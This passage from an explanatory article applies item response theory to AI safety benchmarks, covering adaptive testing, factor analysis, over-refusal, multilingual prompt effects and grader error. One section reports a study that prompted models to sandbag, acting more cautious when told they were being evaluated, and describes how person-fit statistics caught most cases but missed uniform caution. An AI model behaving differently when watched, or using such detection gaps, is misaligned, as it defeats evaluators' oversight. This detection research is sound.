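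An evaluator who knows the difficulties can work out how many passes each value of θ would produce on each test:

| θ | Expected passes on C's test | Expected passes on D's test |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61 | 24 |
| 0 | 76 | 39 |
| 1 | 86 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 | 78 |

In the table, C's score is about 0 if it passes 76 items and D's is about 1 if it passes 59, which puts the two models in the right order. The table also shows that D would have led by 86 to 76 if both had taken C's test, and by 59 to 39 if both had taken D's.

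An evaluator who ignored item difficulty would find C ahead by 17 points, which is 2.6 standard errors from zero, and could publish a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. After correcting for difficulty, D is ahead by 1.0 in θ, with a standard error of 0.36 and a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.7. This calculation assumes the difficulties are known exactly, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate them from other models' responses.

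Truong and colleagues tested the correction on real data from 172 language models and 22 sets of questions covering capabilities and safety. For each set, they left one model out of the difficulty estimates and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The Rasch scores stayed close to the score from the full set, but the averages often did not.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that questions differ in difficulty. They scored models on 50 questions and predicted which of another 50 the models would pass. The Rasch predictions had an AUC of 0.78, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. The average score had an AUC of 0.5, as it must whatever the data, because it predicts the same probability for every question and so can't rank one above another.

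### Item information

The standard error of θ comes from a quantity called *information*. When an AI model takes an item, the result changes the slope of the log-likelihood at θ by a(x − P), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The variance of that contribution is the item's information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

If results are independent, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when P is near 0% or 100%. The table shows the effect for an AI model with θ = 0.

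| Item | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| a = 1, b = −2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| a = 1, b = −5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1,672 |

Items that nearly every model passes are therefore of little use for telling models apart. If one model has a 99.3% chance of passing and a somewhat safer one has 99.8%, both will almost certainly pass, and the evaluator won't learn which is safer. In the invented test, A and B passed every run on 80 of the 100 prompts, so those 80 barely help to separate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all their models had the same result before fitting anything.

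Items that give little information about θ can still be useful, because a long run of passes on easy items lets an evaluator put an upper bound on the failure rate. An evaluator who deletes the easy items to sharpen a ranking should not then report the pass rate on the remaining items as the model's level of safety.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test uses the information formula to choose items one at a time. It gives the model the item that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate from the result, and repeats until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

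Suppose every item has a = 1 and the bank contains items of every difficulty. The test starts at the average score, θ = 0, with an item of difficulty 0. If the AI model passes, the likelihood alone would put θ at infinity, so the software combines it with a standard normal prior, which gives an estimate of 0.40. The next item has a difficulty of 0.40. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.07, and the next item has a difficulty of 0.07. A safe model soon gets mostly hard items, and an unsafe one gets mostly easy items. Their pass rates may end up similar, but their scores can still be compared because all the item difficulties are on one scale.

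Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test-takers and found that adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach 95% reliability. At that level, 95% of the variation in estimated scores reflects real differences between test-takers. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough when selected adaptively from a bank of 5,236. The same number from a much smaller bank was not enough, because a small bank often has no question near the required difficulty. Since the test-takers were simulated, these results assume that real AI models behave as the Rasch model predicts.

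The gain from adaptive testing also depends on how much the items differ in discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive testing cut the number of items by roughly a factor of 100 on benchmarks where discrimination varied widely, and by less on more uniform ones. If all items are about equally informative, selecting them adaptively is little better than selecting them at random.

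### Fixing the scale and estimating the parameters

The two-parameter model depends on θ and b only through a(θ − b). Adding 5 to every score and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every score and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Reversing the sign of every score, difficulty and discrimination has no effect either. All these versions fit the data equally well, so the software needs a convention for selecting one. The usual convention gives θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the tested models and requires discriminations to be positive. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that the order of the models is the same in every version, provided that discriminations can't be negative.

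A score of θ = 1 therefore means one standard deviation safer than the average model in that cohort. If most of the cohort complies with most harmful requests, a model with this score could still be dangerous. To apply an 80% safety threshold, a developer has to convert θ to an expected pass rate on a stated set of items.

An obvious way to fit the model is to estimate every θ and every item parameter at once. Statisticians distrust this because each new AI model brings a new unknown θ, and errors in those estimates can bias the item parameters however many models there are. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, avoid joint estimation for this reason. The standard alternative, *marginal likelihood*, averages over the possible values of θ. For one AI model with results x₁, x₂ and so on, the likelihood is

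∫ Πⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ × (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xⱼ) × φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying these integrals over all the AI models gives a function of the item parameters alone. The software usually maximises it by alternating between two calculations. Given the current item parameters, it works out how plausible each value of θ is for each AI model, and given those plausibilities, it re-estimates the items. It then holds the item parameters fixed and scores each model, normally with the normal prior that keeps perfect scores finite.

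The bias from joint estimation is less serious in AI evaluation than in a short human exam. In the Rasch model with J items, it exaggerates differences in difficulty by a factor of about J/(J − 1), which is 2 for two items but only 1.002 for 500. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) estimates abilities and item parameters together, and its method recovered the true parameters well in simulations with 100 models and 100 items.

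### Linking tests that share few items

The comparison of C and D worked because the difficulties of their items were on one scale. A shared scale requires that some AI models answered items from both tests or that the tests have some items in common. Without either kind of overlap, the evaluator could add 2 to D's score and to the difficulty of every item in D's test and fit the data equally well, so the evaluator could not tell whether C or D is safer.

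When two tests overlap, the simplest approach is to fit one model to all the responses and leave the unanswered cells out of the likelihood. An evaluator who has already fitted a separate Rasch model to each test can instead shift one scale to match the other. For example, if the shared items average a difficulty of 0 on the first test and −1 on the second, the evaluator adds 1 to every score and difficulty from the second test.

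Linking two sets of results through their overlap depends on the assumption that the overlap behaved the same way in both. Takayama and Shimizu joined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, through 22 models that appeared on both. One leaderboard recorded whether the model's answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model gave to the right option. The same models tended to score higher on the first. In safety testing, using a different grader or system prompt for one set of results could produce a similar shift, and the fitted scale would not show it.

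### Many items but few models

Estimating item parameters well requires many test-takers. Human exams often have thousands, but AI evaluations often have thousands of items and only tens or hundreds of models. Running the same models again does not solve this, because a repeat run does not add a new test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu simulated cohorts of 25 to 1,000 models and found that errors in the item parameters shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many distinct models.

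Separation, the problem of infinite best estimates, affects items as well as models when the cohort is small. If every model above a certain score passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. A large cohort does not guarantee a stable fit. Qu and colleagues gave mirt, a standard R package, the results of 2,211 models on six benchmarks, and it failed to converge on four.

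Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of the estimated discrimination is real. They randomly split their cohort into two halves of fewer than 100 AI models each and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other half.

| Discrimination retained by the top 25 items | Without priors | With priors |
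|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items on both benchmarks was luck. Choosing the 25 highest estimates out of several hundred mainly selects those inflated by chance. The priors discourage extreme discriminations and intercepts, which pulls the luckiest estimates back. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% on this check but give an evaluator no information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, which suggests that the priors were not that strong. Even with these priors, the top AdvBench items lost about a third of their discrimination in the other half. Adaptive tests favor items with high estimated discrimination, so they will tend to be less precise than the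 information formula predicts.

The shortage of models also explains a disagreement about whether to estimate discrimination. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted held-out responses no better than the Rasch model, which they attributed to the limited number of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks with a likelihood-ratio test. But their benchmarks had more items than models, so the exact p-values are not very reliable, and equal discrimination had the better BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters heavily, on seven of the eight. Both findings can be right, because items probably differ in discrimination but a small cohort may not show which ones are high. With fewer than about 100 models, the Rasch model or strong priors seem safer.

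### Related models

A long list of models can contain much less information than its length suggests, because many of the models are copies or close variants of each other. Paquin and Jain audited the MMLU results of 1,000 open models. Only 869 were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Paquin and Jain consider the duplication harmless for the item parameters but warn that it inflates any count taken across models.

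Duplicate models may leave the item parameter estimates roughly unchanged, but they make the standard errors too small, just as related prompts do for a pass rate. If 1,000 models fell into 50 groups of 20, and results on an item had a correlation of 0.2 within each group after allowing for θ, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 models would then give about as much information as 208 independent ones.

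When Paquin and Jain split the audit's 1,000 models at random, the item difficulties estimated from the two halves had a correlation of 0.99. But a random split puts closely related models in both halves. When they compared 99 early models with 606 recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.83. They calculate that measurement error alone would have lowered it only to 0.97, so some items became easier or harder relative to the others from one generation to the next. Difficulties estimated from older models may therefore be a poor guide for newer ones.

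An item's difficulty can also differ between model families at a single point in time. Paquin and Jain compared models from several families with Llama models of similar overall ability. In each comparison, between 30% and 45% of the MMLU questions were noticeably easier or harder for the other family than for Llama. MMLU tests knowledge, and the share could be higher or lower for refusals, where developers train their models on different policies.

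### Measuring difficulty instead of inferring it

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems if they have an outside measure of difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the time that skilled people need for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, describes this as inverting item response theory, since it starts from a proxy for difficulty and predicts success. For each AI model, METR fits

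log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the t at which the log-odds are zero. With α = 4 and β = 1, that is 2⁴ = 16 minutes, and the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 6 minutes. The result has a meaning outside the cohort, which θ lacks, and METR can score a new AI model without refitting anything for the others.

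The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good proxy for its difficulty to an AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to AI results and compared the inferred difficulties with human times on METR's tasks. Inferred difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that an expert supplied the human time for 29% of the tasks, because METR had no valid measurement. Their statistical model starts from human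 time and adds random deviations for each task and task family. It predicts held-out results better than a model in which difficulty is linear in log human time. Safety evaluators have no equally obvious outside measure of how hard a harmful request is to refuse.

### What the method assumes

The standard models assume that one trait explains all the systematic differences between AI models. If B has the higher θ, it must be more likely than A to pass each item. In the invented test, B does better overall but A does better on family 19, so a single score misrepresents how the two compare on that request. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one trait was not enough across their eight benchmarks.

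The models also assume that, once θ is known, results on different items are independent. Rewordings of a single request break this assumption. A failed all 25 runs in family 20, and the usual fit would count the five wordings as five independent pieces of evidence. Rewordings can also appear to have high discrimination because each one predicts the others so well, and an adaptive test may then waste runs on near-copies. The evaluator can score each family as one item, or add a family effect as Nguyen and Fithian do.

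Finally, the chance of passing must always rise with θ. That makes sense for an ability such as arithmetic, because getting better at it never makes a sum harder. But safety may be a *propensity*, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. A model that becomes more and more cautious will refuse more harmful requests, but at some point it will also refuse harmless ones, such as a request to explain how to stop a computer program.

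Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the rising curve with a hill. Each item has a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ, and success is likely only when θ lies between them:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a(bᵤ − θ))

The constant A raises the peak of the curve to 100%, and an adjustment to a keeps the chance near 50% at either limit. For an item with limits of −2 and 2 and an initial a of 2, the chance is 100% at θ = 0, 94% at 1, about 50% at 2 and 7% at 3. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the two-parameter model, in which more ability never lowers the chance.

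They took the limits from an AI rater that read each item, so the method doesn't need a large cohort to estimate them, but the rater's errors become errors in the scale. Romero and colleagues later had one AI model write 8,376 items to match stated limits and another rate them without seeing those limits. On a scale with only seven levels, the rater recovered both limits exactly for 30.5% of the items it rated successfully and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

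The evidence that the hill-shaped curve improves predictions is modest so far. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted the results of 12 models on six ordinary benchmarks, with and without propensities. Adding propensities raised the AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks held out of the predictor's training data and by a negligible 0.0015 on benchmarks included in it. The propensities were traits like risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, and did not include refusal of harmful requests.

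The importance of the objection depends on the test. If every item is a clearly harmful request and only a refusal passes, more caution never lowers the score, and the rising curve is adequate. The rising curve fails when a test also includes benign requests, or questions where the safe response is careful help, such as one about medication. The evaluator then needs separate scores for refusal and over-refusal, or a curve that can fall as well as rise.

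Propensities are also easier to change than abilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to set different levels of four propensities in their 12 models. In 37 of the 48 model-propensity pairs, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. An estimate of θ therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and may not hold for the same model in a product with a different prompt.

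## What has item response theory shown about safety benchmarks?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest item response analysis of safety benchmarks and found that one latent safety score cannot summarise how models differ. They used one response per item from up to 192 models and kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

| Benchmark | Tests | Grader | Items kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
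| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering benign requests | AI model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
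| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | Phrase matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

### Three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of eight benchmarks, so every AI model received eight latent scores. They then used *factor analysis*, which explains the correlations among many measures through a few shared traits, called factors. A measure's *loading* is how strongly it depends on a factor. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 on one factor and have no other factor in common, their correlation is 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72. The software searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce all 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks.

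Across 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variance in scores on eight benchmarks, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These figures are for benchmark-level scores, so they don't measure how well three factors would predict a single response.

Scores on two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), which means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones that look harmful. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate correlation with contextual harm (0.65).

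Some of the factor names fit their benchmarks poorly. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it shares the contextual harm factor with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. These two are the only benchmarks graded by phrase matching, so their correlation of 0.58 may partly reflect the grader. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose marks on both.

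The number of factors is also uncertain, since some standard criteria gave three and others gave two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the individual items instead of one score per benchmark, adding a second dimension improved predictions for held-out models about twice as much as adding a third. The only conclusion they consider robust is that there are at least two dimensions.

Even a single benchmark can measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* analysed the HarmBench results of 81 AI models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The best statistical model with one trait gave the actual held-out results a typical probability of 72%. This rose to 77% with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright trait differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a protected text depends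 on whether the AI model memorised it. When the copyright items were excluded, separating the other two types raised the probability by only about one percentage point.

Tests of agents have given even less support for a common trait. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models and found that they ranked differently on two agent-safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm. A rank-based version of the analysis found no factor stronger than those in random data.

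### Averaging opposed benchmarks

A negative correlation between benchmarks makes their average hard to interpret, because the ranking of models can depend on how many benchmarks of each type the suite includes. Suppose the evaluator also gives A and B an over-refusal test, on which A answers 96% of the benign prompts and B answers 88%. Averaging these results with the 89% and 93% from the harmful prompts gives A 92.5% and B 90.5%. If the evaluator instead used four harmful-request benchmarks with similar results and one over-refusal benchmark, B would rank first, with 92.0% to A's 90.4%.

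Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in their data. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.10. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that over-refusal raised the score, made the average easier to estimate. The correlation between model rankings from 25 random items and those from the full suite rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But a more consistent average isn't necessarily a better safety score, because a model could then raise it by refusing harmless questions. Anyone who combines refusal and over-refusal in one score has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

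The trade-off isn't inevitable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and benign instructions for a health-care robot. The correlation between the models' rates of safety violations and over-refusal was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones may produce a stronger trade-off than ordinary instructions do. Both results compare different models, so neither shows what would happen if a developer made one model more cautious.

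### How short can a safety test be?

If many items measure the same trait, a well-chosen few should give nearly the same result as the whole benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had not used to estimate the item parameters. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. The model rankings from the adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. Using ten items instead of the full benchmark cuts the cost by 97% to 99%.

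The advantage of adaptive over random selection fell to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random subsets matched or beat adaptive ones at recovering scores on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score on the whole suite, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

Fixed tests are simpler because every model gets the same items. The researchers built one 25-item test for each factor. These tests had 24% less error than random tests of the same length for refusal strictness and 15% less for truthfulness, but only 3% less for contextual harm.

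Two months earlier, Spagliardi and colleagues studied six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They took the results for four from HELM Safety and ran 29 models themselves on the other two. They measured success by the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark, averaged over many random sets of ten held-out models.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items for a correlation of 0.90 | Largest test on which adaptive selection still led |
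|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 63 |
| WMDP, biology | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 234 |

Adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by 80% to 95% on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 with 3,000. A likely reason is that holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items. Many of the items that seemed most informative probably seemed so by chance.

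Both studies found that short tests can reproduce a broad ranking and that random subsets, once large enough, do as well as adaptively selected ones. Their results conflict on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no real benefit from adaptive selection. The method itself may not explain the conflict, because the studies used different models, graders and numbers of HarmBench items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more than twice as many models to calibrate on.

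A short test can also have a high rank correlation and still put many neighbouring models in the wrong order. If it ranked ten models correctly except for swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on, every model would be in the wrong place and the correlation would still be 0.94. Short tests are good at separating models that differ widely, but they are much less reliable for close competitors like A and B.

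Spagliardi and colleagues also report that latent scores separate models whose pass rates are nearly perfect. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, but their latent scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Most of that spread comes from converting pass rates to a log-odds scale. A model with a pass rate of 95.7% fails 43 items in 1,000 and one with 99.9% fails a single item, a difference of 3.8 in log-odds. The latent scores rank the models in almost the same order as the pass rates, so they add little evidence about which model is safer.

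### Reproducing a score is not validating it

A shortened test has the same flaws as the full one. Because the five prompts in each family score identically in the invented data, an evaluator could keep just one per family and get exactly the same pass rates for A and B with 80% fewer responses. But the short test would show nothing new about requests outside those 20 families, and if the grader mislabelled refusals on the full test, the short test would reproduce those errors.

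Neither study tested whether benchmark scores predict safety in use. That would require comparing the scores with something outside the benchmark, such as how often deployed models give harmful help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that recovering a benchmark's score doesn't show that the score predicts safety in use.

A benchmark may not measure the trait its name suggests. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model that knows no biology would get a high "safety" score. This scoring may be reasonable if the aim is to limit dangerous knowledge, but it has little to do with whether the model refuses harmful requests.

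The published accuracy of short tests may also be too high for new model families, because random splits put related models in both the calibration and test sets. In the larger study, 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Splitting by developer or release date would be a harder and more realistic check.

### Flagging improbable responses

Item response theory also gives a probability for each pattern of passes and fails, so an evaluator can look for models whose patterns are surprising. The statistics used for this are called *person-fit* statistics, because the test-takers were originally people. Their uses include detecting fraud in exams and careless answers in surveys (*Simplicity Above Elegance*, 2026).

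The common statistic l_z starts from the log-likelihood of the responses,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is the result on an item and P is the chance of passing it at the model's estimated θ. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is much less probable than usual for a model with that θ.

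Suppose a test has ten easy items, which a model is expected to pass 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it is expected to pass 30% of the time. A model that passes nine easy and three hard items has an l_z of 0. Another model that passes five easy and seven hard items also has a total of 12, so its pass rate is the same, as is its θ under the Rasch model, but its l_z is −5.0.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for *sandbagging*, which here means looking safer during a test than in ordinary use, though the word usually means deliberately doing badly on a test. They told models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then ran them on 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They worded the instruction in three ways: plainly, with a persona for the model, or with an incentive. It applied to every item, only to the model's weakest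 category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

| Where the model became more cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The method does poorly when the model becomes more cautious on every item, because its responses then look like those of a model that really is safer and has a higher θ. Comparing the model's latent score with an earlier one can catch the change, and a 40-item version of that check flagged 84% of these runs. Using both checks raised detection to between 94% and 97%, whichever items the instruction affected. However, the evaluator needs an earlier score from when the model wasn't sandbagging, and two checks can produce more false alarms than one.

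The researchers set the cutoff for l_z at −0.87 because 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below that value, which makes the false-positive rate 10% for that group. Assuming that l_z follows a standard normal distribution would have given a cutoff of −1.28. Setting the cutoff from real models was sensible because, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* explains, that assumption is wrong when θ is itself an estimate.

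A 10% false-positive rate is still high if sandbagging is rare. If ten of 1,000 models sandbagged selectively, a test with 90% detection would flag nine of them, along with 99 of the other 990 models. Only 8% of the flagged models would be sandbagging, so a flag is a reason to examine a model's responses but doesn't establish that it is sandbagging. Such a test may also flag weak models more often than strong ones, as *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found on medical benchmarks.

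The detection rates come from small samples. The 90% rate is 28 of 31 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 75% to 97% even if the runs were independent. The experiments also didn't include a model trained to hide the difference, which would probably be harder to catch than one following a simple instruction to be cautious.

The same study shows that grades can change between runs even at temperature 0. When the researchers collected responses from the same online services again, the typical service got a different grade on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. Some of these differences came from the graders and some from changes in the responses. Much of this noise averages out in the factor analysis, because each latent score draws on at least 200 items. It matters more for the parameters of single items and for an audit that depends on whether a model failed a few easy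 items.

### One prompt in ten languages

A prompt shows *differential item functioning* when it is harder for one group of models than for another, even among models with the same latent score. A lower score for one group is not enough to show this, because its models could be less safe.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used the idea to compare language versions of the same prompts. They ran 61 configurations of 16 AI models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten runs per prompt. An AI grader labelled the 1.9 million responses. Their model is

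log-odds of a safe response = a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the AI model's safety in English and b is the prompt's difficulty in English. For another language, δ is the change in the model's safety, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. If a is 1, δ is 0 and θ is two units above b, the model passes the English prompt 88% of the time. A language with γ = 0.5 lowers this to 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 2.5 in that language, the chance falls to 27%. This second drop comes from τ, so it is specific to that prompt.

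The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 *anchor* prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages, and used a prior to keep the anchors' τ values near zero. In simulations, this selection worked well when prompts shifted in both directions, but when half of the prompts became harder together, 60% of the chosen anchors had shifted. The τ values are therefore least reliable if translation makes most prompts harder in the same way.

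The most surprising finding, which doesn't need item response theory, is that English had the highest overall rate of unsafe responses in this data set. Earlier work had found models less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations, but those 22 came from only six of the 16 underlying models, and four of the six were versions of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the language explained very little of the gap.

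The τ values help locate faulty prompts, which the averages hide. The largest τ was for a question about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm, which had been mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming up a car. The 43% pass rate on that version is poor evidence of how models respond to Bengali requests for help with car theft. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme cases they checked, when about two would be expected by chance. Another 30 extreme cases had perfect translations, but the native speakers suggested a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

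Ranking configurations by latent score instead of by average rate of unsafe responses also moved 43% of them by at least ten places. Every configuration had answered the same prompts, so the change was not a correction for different tests. Part of the change may arise because θ describes safety in English, whereas the average covers ten languages. The two rankings agreed much more closely within each language.

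Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor across MultiJail's 18 categories of harm. This is compatible with the three factors in the eight-benchmark study, since MultiJail contains neither a truthfulness test nor a separate set of benign requests. The 61 test-takers provide only about as much information as 16 independent models, because configurations of the same AI model differ only in their sampling settings and have almost identical latent scores. The repeated runs are a strength of the study, since an analysis of single runs could miss much of the structure in individual items. In simulated data with exactly one underlying trait, the main component accounted for 24% of the variance with one run per prompt and 73% with ten.

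Differential item functioning is common in translated capability tests too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested just over 100 small models and found that 48% of mathematics items and 32% of general-knowledge items became significantly easier or harder relative to English. Discrimination carried over between languages much less well than difficulty did. A short safety test built from the most discriminating English items may therefore work poorly in Swahili, and an evaluator would need to check it against the full Swahili test.

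The groups can also be developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 HarmBench items on which the two groups differed even when models had the same overall θ. Only one of these items remained when the comparison used separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests. The other differences may have appeared because the overall score combined different behaviours. But the narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers, and models from one developer share much of their training, so it is unclear from these data which explanation is right.

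## How do grading errors affect the results?

Every 1 or 0 in the table of results is a grader's label, and graders make mistakes. In the invented test, the grader flagged 11% of A's responses and 7% of B's as unsafe, and the calculations so far assume these labels are all correct. If the grader sometimes flags a good refusal or passes a harmful answer, the pass rate is biased, and collecting more responses narrows the interval around the wrong value without removing the bias.

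### From flagged responses to unsafe ones

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that a grader flags as unsafe, and *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. To estimate them, evaluators ask people to label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, and treat the human labels as the truth.

Let u be the true share of unsafe responses. The flagged responses are the unsafe ones that the grader catches plus the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

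flagged rate = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

Collecting the terms in u gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × u + (1 − specificity)

and solving for u gives the correction:

u = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

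Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 5% of responses as unsafe. The corrected rate of unsafe responses is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87, or 2.3%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 23 are unsafe. The grader flags about 21 of those and about 29 of the 977 safe ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong, even though it labels 97% of all responses correctly.

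### Why small errors matter most when failures are rare

With this grader, a model that never fails would still have a flagged rate of 3%. When true failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, and the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact specificity. The table keeps sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | Corrected rate if 5% are flagged | Corrected rate if 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
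| 98% | 3.4% | 54.5% |
| 97% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| 96% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 95% | 0% | 52.9% |

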